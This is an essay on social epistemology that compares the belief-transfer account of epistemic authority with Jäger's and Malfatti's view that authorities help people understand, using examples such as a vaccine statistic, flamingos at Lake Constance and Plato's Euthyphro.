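# Epistemic authorities who help others understand, and not only believe

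## What are epistemic authority and understanding?

An epistemic authority is a person or group substantially better placed than you, in some domain and at some time, to reach a goal such as true belief or understanding. A virologist is an authority on viruses for most people, and a parent is an authority on arithmetic for a small child. The concept belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people rely on one another to find things out. Nearly everyone relies on others, for example, to know how old the Earth is or what dose of a medicine is safe.

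Philosophers disagree about what epistemic authorities do for others. On the belief-transfer account, which has dominated the recent debate, an authority's main role is to give others true beliefs or knowledge, for example by answering their questions. A rival account began with Christoph Jäger's idea of a "Socratic authority", who helps others weigh and order reasons. Its defenders, among them Michel Croce and Federica Malfatti, think that authorities also, or above all, help people understand. To choose between the two accounts, we need a fairly exact idea of what an authority is and what understanding adds to true belief.

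### Authorities and experts

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the debate, treats authority as relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal. A virologist is an authority for you but perhaps not for her colleague, and she is not an authority on plumbing. Authority can also lapse. If a doctor who used to give sound advice tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should stop treating her as your authority on medicine. The goal matters because the person who knows the most facts about a subject need not be the one who understands it best.

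The word "substantially" in the definition rules out small advantages. Jäger notes that if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. He sets no exact threshold, since the right gap depends on the domain, the goals and the stakes. The gap can also be too wide, as a specialist who uses technical vocabulary in every sentence may be of little use to a beginner.

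Being an authority is different from being thought to be one. Some philosophers define authority through belief alone, so that a woman is an authority for you if you think she is much better placed than you are. This has the odd result that two people could each be the other's authority on the same question at the same time, and that someone who knows less than you do could be your authority. On an objective definition, she must really be better placed, whatever anyone thinks. Jäger favours combining the two, so that she must be better placed and you must correctly believe that she is. In a fuller version, you must also correctly believe that her advantage enables her to help you reach your own goals and that she is prepared to do so. Jäger and Malfatti (2020), in *The social fabric of understanding*, likewise reserve the word for people who are really competent and call the others merely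 reputational authorities. Charlatans don't count as authorities on such a definition, but as Jäger admits, it doesn't address the practical problem that people often pick the wrong authorities.

Experts are a different class of people from epistemic authorities, though the two overlap. The most influential definition of an expert comes from the American epistemologist Alvin Goldman. In *Experts* (2001), he says that an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Someone could meet that condition just by avoiding a few false beliefs that nearly everyone else holds, so Goldman adds that an expert must have a substantial body of true beliefs, though he concedes that the threshold is vague. An expert must also have the skills to use those beliefs to reach true answers to new questions, and will normally know the state of the evidence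 and what other prominent researchers make of it. Goldman allows a weaker sense of "expert" for someone who knows the evidence and other researchers' views but is largely wrong on the field's main questions.

An expert can meet these conditions without anyone relying on her. Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, imagines a Professor Ivory Tower, a leading figure in quantum mechanics who has no students and shares her results with nobody. She is an expert but not an authority for anyone. The football manager José Mourinho is an expert in tactics whoever he is talking to, and an authority for any amateur coach, but he may not be an authority for his old mentor Louis van Gaal. Someone can also be an authority without being an expert. In an example from Jäger and Malfatti, a primary-school teacher is an authority on arithmetic for her pupils but is not an expert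 mathematician.

Croce goes further and requires an ongoing relationship between the authority and the person she serves, arguing that she cannot otherwise respond to that person's needs. Jäger and Malfatti set a looser condition, which includes learning from books, radio and documentaries. The looser condition seems preferable for general purposes, since the reader of a good textbook depends on its author. But Croce has a point, because the author will never hear what a particular reader has misunderstood.

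Much of what people get from authorities comes through testimony, which philosophers define broadly as any spoken or written telling from which someone may learn. How much you should trust testimony depends partly on what you know about the person giving it. In Goldman's example, someone you pass in the street utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you understand but have never considered. Whether you should believe it depends a good deal on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old.

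If you believe the proposition because of the professor, you have no proof of it, only a reason to think that she has one. Goldman used this distinction against the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. A hearer may not know the expert's reasons for a claim and still have decent reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. Her belief can then be justified even if she cannot explain why it is true.

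### The belief-transfer account

Linda Zagzebski gives the fullest statement of the belief-transfer account in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which set much of the agenda for the debate. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, still calls her theory the classical one. Zagzebski defines an authority as someone who does what you would do if you were more conscientious, or better at reaching the truth, which is what conscientiousness aims at. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) explains being conscientious as "using our faculties in the best way we can to get the truth".

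Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, gives two tests for when you are entitled to treat someone this way. On the first, which is the important one here, another person's belief has authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what she believes than by trying to work the matter out yourself. On the second, it has authority if you conscientiously judge that a belief you take from her is more likely to hold up when you later reflect on it than one you work out yourself. Philosophers call these the justification theses.

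The most disputed part of Zagzebski's account is the preemption thesis, which concerns what you should do with your own reasons once you have found an authority. Ordinarily you add new evidence to the evidence you already have. Zagzebski holds that the fact that an authority believes something instead replaces your other reasons on that question. In one of Croce's examples, you catch sight of a bird and think, without much confidence, that it is a chaffinch. A passing ornithologist says that it is a red cardinal. If you were adding up evidence, you would weigh your glimpse against her word and perhaps keep a little credence that it is a chaffinch. If you preempt, you believe that it is a red cardinal on her word alone.

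When this happens, you still have your own reasons, and Zagzebski insists that you are not ignoring them. You no longer use them to settle this question, but they still support your beliefs on other matters, where the ornithologist is not an authority for you.

The main argument for such a strong rule is based on track records. Zagzebski takes it from the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz, who first applied it to political authority. Raz reasoned that if you always go along with someone more reliable than you, your rate of mistakes falls to match hers, and that if you let your own judgement interfere, you will do worse than that.

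Suppose the authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind correctly and you answer 70% correctly. If you always follow her, you will be right 90% of the time. If you overrule her whenever you disagree, you will be right 70% of the time, and if you overrule her in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements, 80%. If your mistakes are independent of hers, you will disagree on about 34 questions in every 100, and she will be right on 27 of those and you on 7. To beat 90%, you would have to identify a group of these disagreements in which you are right more often than she is. That is possible in principle, for instance if you sometimes have information she lacks, but a general feeling that she must be wrong this time is not enough.

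This argument is hard to fault as a case for adopting the authority's answer when you have nothing else to go on. Philosophers still argue about whether it also shows that her belief should replace your reasons instead of merely outweighing them. But for the question of what authorities are for, it matters more that the argument measures success only by correct answers. Someone could follow the authority faithfully, get 90% of the answers right, and be unable to explain why any of them was right.

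### Knowing that, understanding why, understanding a subject

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Zagzebski in her wider work helped bring understanding back into epistemology around the end of the twentieth century, complaining that the field had become one-sided in its attention to knowledge. Knowledge can involve very little, as in the same article's example of knowing that it is raining just by opening your eyes, while knowing almost nothing about why it is raining, what rain consists of or when it will stop.

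Understanding why something is so requires more. To understand why a house burnt down, you must at least identify the right cause. If you blame an arsonist when faulty wiring started the fire, you don't understand why the house burnt down, however coherent your explanation is. Most writers agree on this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*.

A person can also understand a whole subject, such as climate change or US politics, which philosophers call "objectual" understanding. This means grasping how the parts of the subject fit together, including what supports or explains what. She has to see the connections between pieces of information for herself and be able to use them. A student who has memorised facts from a textbook may know a great deal about the French Revolution but have very little of this understanding. Objectual understanding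 is not sharply separate from understanding why, since, as Jäger and Malfatti observe, even a single event is hard to understand without some idea of how its explanation fits with the rest of the domain. Still, Jäger, both alone and with Malfatti, mainly has the understanding of whole subjects in mind when crediting authorities with more than passing on beliefs.

The Harvard philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose theory Jäger and Malfatti build on, thinks that understanding a subject is not just a matter of having enough true beliefs about it. In *An Anatomy of Understanding*, Elgin (2023) points to science, which gives us understanding partly through models, idealisations and outright distortions. In an earlier example of hers, a seven- or eight-year-old believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking this is false, since humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor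 that was not an ape. Yet the child has some grasp of evolution, and certainly a better one than a child who thinks humans did not evolve at all.

Duncan Pritchard, another epistemologist, answers part of this by arguing that a chemist who uses the ideal gas law knows that no real gas obeys it exactly, so she is working with a useful fiction and need not have any false belief. That seems right about the chemist but less convincing about the child, who believes what she says. Still, few philosophers would say that understanding requires no truth at all, because then a coherent delusion would count as understanding. If Elgin is even partly right, a teacher can improve a pupil's understanding with a good simplification that is not quite true, and we would wrongly count this as a failure if we looked only at how many true beliefs the pupil gained.

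Other philosophers reply that understanding reduces to knowledge. Jäger and Malfatti do not settle that dispute, and they do not think their view of authority depends on the outcome. They argue that even if understanding were only knowledge, improving a whole network of connected beliefs would be a much more ambitious service than passing on single beliefs.

Understanding also comes in degrees, and Elgin distinguishes three dimensions along which it varies: breadth, depth and significance. Breadth is how much of the subject a person understands. A home baker who understands how dough rises understands bread more broadly if she also knows what happens in the oven and why loaves go stale. Depth is how detailed and how tightly connected a person's understanding is. A baker who knows only that dough rises faster in a warm place understands rising less deeply than one who sees that yeast feeds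 on sugars in the dough and gives off gas, that warmth speeds this up, and that kneading builds the stretchy network that traps the gas.

Significance is the hardest of the three to pin down. It concerns how much weight a person gives to each fact, and whether she can tell which ones matter. Imagine two bakers who accept the same facts about yeast, flour, salt and heat, and who both produce a flat loaf on a winter morning. One thinks at once of the cold kitchen, while the other tries a new brand of flour, then less salt, then longer kneading. If you told the second baker to check the temperature first, she would have one more true belief and probably a better loaf, but the advice might not help her much with the next problem.

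## Why might an authority's task be to help others understand?

Jäger thinks a theory of authority should account for the understanding that the second baker still lacks once she has the right advice. He argues for this in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015, in print 2016), a paper for a symposium on Zagzebski's book. He calls her view "Hobbesian", after Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted subjects to submit to a sovereign's judgement. He names his own approach after Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues mostly asks questions and denies that he knows the answers.

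### The argument from understanding

Jäger's argument starts from what people want when they disagree with an authority. According to Croce, it concerns important subjects such as philosophy, scientific research, politics and religion, and everyday situations in which understanding matters more than having the right belief. Suppose a student thinks that nobody has free will and her professor disagrees. She might be more likely to be right if she adopted the professor's belief, but few students would take a philosophy course for that reason.

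Croce gives the everyday example of a man who thinks that tuna tartare is baked for half an hour. A chef who tells him only that it isn't has corrected his belief, but the man still doesn't know how to make the dish, which is raw tuna cut into strips or cubes and served with a sauce or salad. A defender of the belief-transfer account could say that the chef passed on too few true beliefs. The student's case is a better example because she may already know most of the arguments about free will and still be unsure how strong they are.

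This first step holds only for people who have the goals it describes. Many voters want to know which party to support but don't want to study tax policy. According to Croce, Jäger also accepts that in several ordinary situations the rational thing is to drop your own reasons and believe what the authority believes. In Croce's example, a patient asks his doctor for a cough remedy and she tells him that his real problem is acid reflux, so he should give up his own diagnosis and accept hers.

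In the second step, Jäger proposes that you understand a subject better the more aware you are of how much each available reason counts for or against the claims that belong to it. Popowicz (2019) notes in a doctoral dissertation, *Epistemic Authority, Autonomy, and Humility*, that Jäger offers this as a description of only one type of understanding. That restriction is wise, because someone could know exactly how strongly a falling barometer and every other sign predict a storm without knowing why storms form. The proposal works better for philosophy or politics, where a good part of understanding a dispute is knowing which considerations are serious.

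The third step brings in Zagzebski's rule of preemption. If you hold a belief only because the authority holds it, your own reasons no longer support it or count against it, and you have no occasion to find out which of them were good. Jäger calls a belief "properly based" on a reason if you hold it for that reason and you believe, truly and rationally, that the reason supports it well enough. So when your own reasons were good, preempting stops your belief from being properly based on them.

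The loss is easiest to see when the authority agrees with you. Suppose you think, without being sure, that the bird in the tree is a red cardinal, and an ornithologist confirms it. Her agreement is some evidence that you saw the bird correctly, yet preemption requires you to stop relying on what you saw. Jäger doubts that anyone can do this while still regarding the observation as a good reason, and writes that he would not know how to proceed if someone asked him to.

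Preemption may not prevent understanding, since Zagzebski lets you keep your reasons in mind. You could believe the ornithologist today and spend the winter learning about birds. To show that preemption and understanding exclude each other, Jäger also needs to claim that you can't see something as a good reason for a belief without letting it help support that belief. This is plausible but not obvious. A weaker claim is enough for his main purpose. If people often go to authorities for understanding, and preemption does nothing to provide it, then a theory that defines authority by preemption leaves out something authorities do.

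In a later survey of the debate, Jäger observes that schoolteachers and university professors, who are among the most typical epistemic authorities, usually don't want their pupils to replace their own reasons with the teacher's views. They want pupils to see when they are right, and where and why they have gone wrong. He thinks the teacher may also come to understand the subject better through such exchanges. Jäger's observation is good evidence about what teachers are for, but it doesn't automatically extend to pharmacists or weather forecasters, who have less time for each person and often have no reason to want more than for that person to take the right dose or bring an umbrella.

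Jäger (2016) defines a Socratic authority as someone who has a higher ratio of true to false beliefs in the domain than the person she helps, is better at assessing evidence, reasons and methods of investigation, and can communicate these insights to others. Someone who talks with her will typically have reason to change his mind if they disagreed, and will also see what was right and wrong in his own reasoning and what is right in hers.

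### An illustration with a vaccine

In a hypothetical case, an infection spreads through a group of 100 people, 90 of whom are vaccinated against it. Nine of the vaccinated people and five of the unvaccinated fall ill. A student notices that most of the ill, 9 out of 14, were vaccinated, and starts to doubt that the vaccine works.

The student asks a doctor, who says only that the vaccine does work. If the student preempts, she now has a true belief from a reliable source. The 9 out of 14 figure no longer affects what she believes about the vaccine, but she has no idea what was wrong with it.

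Suppose instead that she goes to a second doctor, who asks how many people in the group were vaccinated. The student finds out that 90 were and 10 were not. She works out that 9 of the 90 vaccinated people fell ill, or 10%, against 5 of the 10 unvaccinated people, or 50%. Most of the ill were vaccinated because nearly everyone was. If the vaccine had made no difference, about 90% of the 14 ill people, or 12 or 13, should have been vaccinated. Only 9 were, so the figure that worried her was not evidence against the vaccine, and once she knows that 90 people were vaccinated, it counts somewhat in the vaccine's favour.

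She can also see when her worry would have been justified. If only 40 people had been vaccinated and the same numbers had fallen ill, the rates would have been 22.5% for the vaccinated and about 8% for the rest. The first student, who simply took the doctor's word, can't tell these situations apart. If she later reads that most people hurt in car crashes were wearing seat belts, she may well make the same mistake.

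A good authority would add that the comparison isn't conclusive, because the group is small and the people who chose to be vaccinated may have been healthier or more careful to begin with. These caveats also help the student judge how strong a reason is, and she could apply them the next time someone shows her two percentages.

Her gain is modest. She knows no more than before about the immune system or how the vaccine acts on it, and by Jäger's own measure she has become aware of the weight of one reason among many. Popowicz argues that "understanding" is too strong a word for what such authorities generally provide. He prefers to say that they help people make sense of their own position by showing how certain reasons bear on certain conclusions. This seems right for a single conversation, but a teacher with a whole school year might reasonably hope that a long series of such conversations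 would amount to understanding the subject.

### Does a Socratic authority have to know the answer?

Jäger's definition requires a Socratic authority to have a better ratio of true to false beliefs than the person she helps. This is awkward because Jäger says in the later survey that Socratic authorities typically won't pass on knowledge of the subject itself, since, like Plato's Socrates, they may not have any.

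The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. If a layperson has 60 true and 40 false beliefs about justice, and a cautious philosopher has 9 true beliefs and 1 false one, the philosopher has a much better ratio of true to false beliefs but many fewer truths. Some of those nine may also fall short of knowledge. Still, someone who withheld judgement about everything would have no ratio, and it is hard to see what the ratio has to do with being helpful. A statistician with no opinion about this vaccine could have asked the student the same question the second doctor did.

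Croce mentions a possible repair, counting only beliefs central to the subject. That would help an authority who gets unimportant details wrong, but it makes things worse for Socrates, because the central questions are the ones he says he can't answer.

It is probably better to drop the ratio and keep the requirement of superior skill in assessing reasons. A Socratic authority would then be a little like Goldman's weaker sort of expert, who knows the state of the evidence but may be wrong about the main questions. She may lack the answer, but she needs to be right, or at least much more often right than her pupil, about which considerations bear on it and how strongly. A campaigner against vaccination might ask a student "How many of the people who fell ill were vaccinated?" and stop there. His question is Socratic in form, and the student would feel that she had worked out the conclusion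 for herself, but he fails as an authority because he is wrong about what the figure supports, or doesn't care.

### Zagzebski's reply

Zagzebski (2016), in *Replies to Christoph Jäger and Elizabeth Fricker*, continued to defend preemption. According to Croce, she replied to the red cardinal case that you can see nothing about the bird that the ornithologist hasn't already noticed, so you would be deluding yourself to think that adding your glimpse to the ornithologist's judgement made the belief better supported. She also considers it irrelevant whether people can stop relying on their own reasons, because her theory is about what it is rational to do.

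Croce thinks this works for the ornithologist but not for every authority. He imagines that you have lost your glasses and believe there is a red cardinal in the tree because you recognise its song. Your sister, who doesn't know what a red cardinal sounds like, looks up and tells you that it is one. She is better placed than you, but she doesn't have your evidence. The sighting and the song together support the belief better than the sighting alone, so it would be a mistake to discard the song.

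Jäger had also asked what you should do if two authorities disagree, or if one authority keeps changing her mind. According to Popowicz, Zagzebski answers the first problem by saying that you go to an authority so that someone more conscientious can do work you have no time to do yourself. If you hire a financial adviser for this reason, you needn't worry that another adviser would say something different. Popowicz finds this unconvincing, because a disagreement between experts gives you reason to think that at least one of them is mistaken, and practical reasons for leaving a matter to someone aren't reasons to think that she is right.

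Zagzebski replies to the second problem that it is sometimes best to follow the trend of authoritative opinion, as with a scientific consensus in medicine, and sometimes best to suspend judgement, as in religion and philosophy. But religion and philosophy are two of the subjects from which Jäger drew his argument. If a layperson often shouldn't adopt an authority's conclusion there, then on the belief-transfer account it is less clear what she would want from an authority. Jäger can answer that she can still learn how the considerations on each side fit together while she makes up her mind or declines to.

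These replies defend preemption as a way of getting true beliefs, but they leave Jäger's point about understanding largely unanswered. Croce says that Zagzebski takes no stand on whether her account of authority over belief also applies to understanding. He adds in her defense that a person's needs may include an explanation, and that an authority sensitive to those needs would supply one. Zagzebski's definition of an authority is also consistent with the chef explaining the whole recipe.

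Her emphasis on truth does raise a difficulty for Jäger. If laypeople keep weighing their own reasons, some of them will reach the wrong conclusion. The vaccine student might, for example, if she can't do the arithmetic needed to answer the second doctor's question. Jäger says only that people who engage with a Socratic authority will *typically* see what was wrong with their reasoning. Popowicz asks whether those who don't should go on weighing the evidence despite their poor grasp of it, or preempt after all.

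Jäger can answer, in line with what he says elsewhere, that people who can't follow an explanation should rely on the authority's word. His survey counts his own 2016 paper among the moderate criticisms of preemption, on which preemption is acceptable when a layperson is completely clueless and knows the authority to be highly reliable. So the student should believe that the vaccine works because the doctor says so. The authority then tries to provide understanding in addition to testimony, and the layperson can still rely on the testimony if the attempt fails. But this concedes a good deal to Zagzebski, because the belief-transfer account would still apply to a great many ordinary exchanges, including most of those in which the layperson is in a hurry.

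Popowicz also doubts whether a Socratic authority exercises any *authority*. He agrees with Zagzebski that an authority must have some power to give other people reasons. If the second doctor only asks a good question and the student sees the rest for herself, the percentages convince her, and the doctor's standing seems to give her no further reason. A classmate could have asked the same question. Croce likewise remarks that Socratic questioning can succeed even if the learner has no idea that the questioner knows better. This is hard to reconcile with Jäger's later definition, on which you must correctly believe that the authority can help you.

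Part of the answer, according to Jäger's original proposal, is that authorities give people "higher-order reasons", meaning reasons about their reasons, for putting their own considerations in the right place. Suppose a doctor tells a student, "You can't conclude anything from that figure until you know how many were vaccinated." Because he is a doctor, she has a stronger reason to stop relying on the figure than a classmate could have given her, even before she sees why. His standing also gives her a reason to think the question is worth pursuing. She might never have worked out the rates without his word, though she no longer needs it once she has.

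### Is the Socratic account too narrow?

Croce accepts that authorities can serve understanding, but he thinks that Jäger's account excludes many people we ordinarily call authorities. In his illustration of Socratic authority, a child believes that boats float because fish hold them up. The child's grandmother asks how many fish are under the yacht in the harbour, and he says there are hundreds. She asks why no fishermen are trying to catch them. He is puzzled, so she asks whether fish also hold him up when he lies in the water. He answers that there are no fish around him when he swims and that only the water makes him float. Her questions have led him to give up his theory without her telling him why boats float.

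On another occasion the same child thinks that fish come to the surface to breathe once a day, at night, when nobody can catch them. This time his grandmother gives him a better explanation. Croce says that she is an authority for him here too, but that Jäger can't count her as one because she has used none of Socrates's skill in questioning. Croce argues that Jäger also can't count people who supply only true beliefs. This would matter for the theory of testimony, because we think that an expert's word gives us a stronger reason to believe something than the word of someone no better placed than we are, and Croce says that the expert's authority explains the difference.

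The complaint about the grandmother seems to rest more on the name "Socratic" than on Jäger's definition. The definition requires an authority to have superior methodological insight and be able to communicate it, but not to teach by asking questions. In the survey, Jäger says that such authorities help people both by introducing them to new reasons and by showing them how to rearrange old ones, and introducing new reasons sounds much like telling. A grandmother who explains how fish breathe could qualify if she is better than the child at judging explanations, which is a modest requirement.

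The complaint about people who merely inform is stronger. If every epistemic authority has to be a Socratic one, then a doctor who correctly tells a patient what dose to take, but has no talent for explaining it, is not an authority for that patient, which is hard to believe. Some of Jäger's wording in 2016 does suggest that every authority must be Socratic. In a passage that Popowicz quotes, he seems to define authority in general, saying that an epistemic authority is someone who succeeds more often in reaching the truth and can also "foster the subject's overall insight into the problem under consideration".

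A natural reply is that Jäger is describing one kind of authority, which is how Popowicz reads him. In the survey, Jäger objects that a definition based on preemption misses "an important kind of epistemic authority or an important aspect of the notion". Jäger and Malfatti call fostering understanding "a crucial" function of authorities, but they don't say it is the only one. On this reading, both the doctor who gives the dose and the one who asks about the vaccination rate are authorities.

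After this reply, Jäger can no longer say that the belief-transfer account is wrong about all authorities, only that it is wrong about some of them or leaves out part of their work. Croce's conclusion is similar, since he treats Socratic authority as a special case within a wider theory. This narrower position seems to me more defensible anyway, because the argument from understanding is based on what people want in certain subjects and so could not show what they want in all of them.

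### Experts as advisers

Lackey, another critic of preemption, reaches a similar view by a different argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. She contrasts Zagzebski's expert-as-authority model, which includes preemption, with the expert-as-adviser model, which she defends. In the adviser model, hearers weigh an expert's testimony along with their other evidence. Her example is a criminal trial. Nobody tells jurors to believe whatever an expert witness believes, and if they had to, there would be little point in having a jury.

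An adviser doesn't ask people simply to take her word, so it helps if she gives reasons, answers questions and attends to their worries. Lackey thinks this makes an adviser far more likely to cultivate understanding than an authority in the preemptive sense. A hospital ethics consultant, for instance, has to lay out a hard decision clearly for a patient's family and listen to what they value. If she is dogmatic, they may feel bullied and ignore her even when she is right.

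Lackey also describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, but Matilda learned it from a competent colleague who read the scans and had no time to tell her anything else. She knows that the patient has cancer but can't answer questions about why anyone thinks so. Lackey holds that Matilda is not in a position to assert the diagnosis as an expert, because an expert must be able to respond to questions and challenges. The patient has received a true belief from a reliable source, so it is hard to explain what went wrong using the belief-transfer account.

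Jäger allows preemption in some circumstances, but Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that we should never believe preemptively. She doesn't think this makes us less accurate. If an expert is reliable enough, you can give the expert's word so much weight that it always outweighs your own reasons, and you will be right exactly as often as someone who preempts. This is useful to Jäger as well, because it means a layperson can examine her own reasons without being right less often.

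She claims a practical advantage too. When experts disagree, a layperson often can't tell which is more reliable, but can tell which one explains things clearly, listens and is open-minded. That is true, but it helps less than it seems to, because the campaigner who asked the student about the 9 out of 14 might also be an excellent listener. Lackey says that someone wholly unreliable is no expert, however well she argues. The layperson therefore still needs some way to check reliability, and clear explanation is at best a weak sign of it.

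Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, argues in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that encouraging laypeople to use their own reasons helps conspiracy theories spread and undermines trust in experts. The vaccine student, left alone with her 9 out of 14, shows how this can happen. Grundmann thinks laypeople should typically defer without using any of their own reasons about the subject, but he doesn't want blind obedience. According to Jäger's survey, he lets laypeople check whether other authorities disagree or whether the expert has made a logical mistake, and in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) he again tries to respect expert authority without exempting it from rational scrutiny. His warning applies to a student who decides the question by herself, but less to one who examines her reasoning with a doctor's help and takes the doctor's word in the meantime.

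*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) groups Jäger and Lackey as defenders of "total evidence" views, on which an authority's testimony adds to your own reasons and doesn't replace them. Both do hold this, but a person can add up reasons without understanding them. Suppose the student follows the weighing rule and sets the first doctor's word against her 9 out of 14. The doctor's word far outweighs the figure, so she believes that the vaccine works. But she still wrongly counts the figure as a point against it, and to correct that, someone has to show her the 90.

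## How does an authority improve another person's understanding?

The vaccine student misunderstood how one figure fitted with the rest of her beliefs. Jäger and Malfatti offer a general account of how authorities correct such mistakes, based on Elgin's theory of understanding. Elgin thinks people understand a subject better as their system of thought about it approaches reflective equilibrium, a state in which its parts fit together and support one another. Jäger and Malfatti add that people often can't reach it without an authority's help.

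### Understanding as a kind of balance

A system of thought, in Elgin's sense, includes a person's beliefs, methods, goals, and standards for what counts as a good reason. A juror might have no conflicting beliefs about a trial and still rely on a method she would reject if she thought about it, such as trusting whoever sounds most confident.

The idea of reflective equilibrium comes from logic. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we justify particular inferences by showing that they agree with general principles of reasoning, and justify the principles by showing that they match the inferences we actually make. John Rawls later applied the idea to moral judgements and principles, and named it. In Elgin's version, you start from whatever you are already inclined to accept and revise it until it is consistent and its parts support one another. The beliefs that bread contains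 yeast and that Paris is in France are consistent, for example, but neither supports the other. Support can be stronger or weaker, and Jäger and Malfatti compare a weaker equilibrium to a tightrope walker who struggles with a tilted pole but stays on the rope.

Revising your beliefs is hard because you can know that something has to change without knowing what. Suppose you believe that water boils at 100°C, and on a mountain you find it boiling at 90°C. You could blame the thermometer or give up your belief about water. The best revision is to restrict the belief to sea level, but you are unlikely to think of that unless you know something about air pressure. Someone who knows more can help you find that revision.

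### Noticed, unnoticed and denied

Jäger and Malfatti distinguish several ways in which a system can be out of balance. One of Galileo's arguments, which Elgin (2020) mentions for another purpose in *Replies*, gives a good example. Many people think that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and also that tying a slow thing to a fast thing slows the fast one down. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one, the second belief implies that the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so the first belief implies that it should fall faster.

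Imagine that Anna, Ben and Clara all start with these beliefs. Anna has noticed the contradiction but doesn't know which belief to give up, a state that Jäger and Malfatti call reflective imbalance. An authority can tell her to drop the belief about weight and explain that feathers fall slowly because of the air. Ben hasn't noticed the contradiction, so his imbalance is unreflective. Jäger and Malfatti say little about how to help people like Ben, but presumably an authority would have to start by asking him about the tied stones.

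Clara has an illusion of balance: she has thought about falling objects and is sure that her views fit together, but they don't. The question about the tied stones would be a good one for her too, but she is more likely to resist it because she thinks she has already checked her views. The authority has to show her both that her views conflict and that she missed the conflict when she checked.

People can also make the opposite mistake and think that their views conflict when they don't. The vaccine student nearly did this. The vaccine could work even if most of the ill were vaccinated, and the second doctor's question helped her see how.

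### The flamingos at Lake Constance

The main example in Jäger and Malfatti's paper is inspired by a real incident. One December, a man walking along the Swiss shore of Lake Constance sees what looks like a flock of flamingos. He is fairly sure wild flamingos don't live there, so he phones the local ornithological society and asks whether the birds might have escaped from a zoo. An ornithologist agrees that wild flamingos have never before lived in Switzerland or this far north in Europe. But she says a wild flock has settled at the lake this winter, and the society knows it didn't come from a zoo. Its experts think the birds came because climate change has made winters at the lake much milder.

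The man has told her what he saw, what he believes about wild flamingos, and what he guesses about the zoo. From this she infers that he probably thinks the lake is too cold for flamingos, which is why he finds the sight strange. She also assumes he knows roughly what climate change is, since she doesn't stop to explain it.

The important fact she gives the man is that winters have become milder. Before the call, his beliefs about climate change had nothing to do with birds, but now they help explain what he saw. He now believes that wild flamingos didn't use to live at the lake, which doesn't conflict with seeing them there. He also no longer needs to suppose that the birds came from a zoo. If he still finds that explanation plausible, she can tell him that the birds have no tags and that there is no zoo nearby.

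Suppose she had said only that the birds were wild. This is true within the story, so on the belief-transfer account she would have done her job. But the man would have been more puzzled than before, because he would still have thought that wild flamingos couldn't survive there. I think the example is most useful for showing how a true belief from a reliable source can leave someone's system of thought in worse order than a false guess did.

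In one version of the story, the man also doubts that the lake has the right food for flamingos, and even after her full answer, it isn't obvious how milder winters would change that.

Jäger and Malfatti compare the authority's work to irrigation. A farmer watering a huge system of terraces makes slow progress alone until a visitor with maps shows him which channel to open to flood several fields at once. The fact about winters is a little like that channel, because it can explain other things besides flamingos. In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) retells the flamingo story with a teacher and a pupil on a school trip in mid-November. The teacher points out that they are both in shirts and reminds the pupil of the green parrots they saw in the school courtyard the week before.

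### Socrates and Euthyphro

Someone with an illusion of balance, unlike the man at the lake, isn't aware of being puzzled, so the authority may have to dispel the illusion before she can improve his understanding. Jäger and Malfatti's model for this is Socrates, and their main example is Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*.

Euthyphro is confident that he knows what piety is. He defines the pious as whatever the gods love. Socrates gets him to agree that the gods quarrel about what is right, so one god may love what another hates. The same act could then be both pious and impious, which Euthyphro can't accept. His later definitions also fail, and he complains that his arguments won't stay where he puts them. He finally leaves, promising to continue another time.

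Euthyphro leaves his conversation with Socrates without a definition of piety, so on the belief-transfer account he seems to have gained very little. Jäger and Malfatti think that this sort of refutation helps people make progress, and there is a case that it helped Euthyphro. He began like Clara and should have ended like Anna, aware of a conflict that he didn't know how to resolve. But he may simply have been in a hurry to get away, and Plato doesn't tell us whether he thought about the conversation afterwards.

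Losing confidence is not a benefit in itself. A clever barrister can make an honest witness doubt what she clearly saw without improving her understanding. Socrates improves Euthyphro's understanding only if the conflicts he exposes are real and Euthyphro can see why they are.

### Epistemic empathy

Socrates can corner people so quickly partly because he anticipates what they will say. When someone makes a claim, he often guesses what else that person believes, then draws out the belief that conflicts with the claim. He does this through what Jäger and Malfatti call epistemic empathy, the ability to put yourself in another person's epistemic position and explore part of it to learn how the world appears from there.

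You can empathise with someone's thinking without agreeing with it. The ornithologist can see why the caller thinks an escape from a zoo is likely without believing it herself. But your reading of the other person has to be at least partly right. If your neighbour's partner has left her and you feel miserable on her behalf when she is delighted, you are not empathising with her. The same is true if you misread what someone thinks.

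Epistemic empathy can be shallow or deep, depending on how many aspects of someone's thinking about a matter it captures. A doctor may know only that her patient thinks antibiotics cure colds. Her empathy is deeper if she also knows that he thinks so because his last cold went away three days after he took some. She can then ask him how long his colds last when he takes nothing. Empathy can also be local, covering only certain areas of a person's thought, or more extended. The doctor's would be more extended if she also knew what he thinks of drug companies and how he decides which websites to believe.

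An authority cannot always take another person's perspective. The two people may be too different, and Jäger and Malfatti allow that some perspectives may be inaccessible in principle to anyone who hasn't had certain experiences. For example, an authority on pain relief who has never had a migraine may never fully grasp how her migraine patient's choices look to him.

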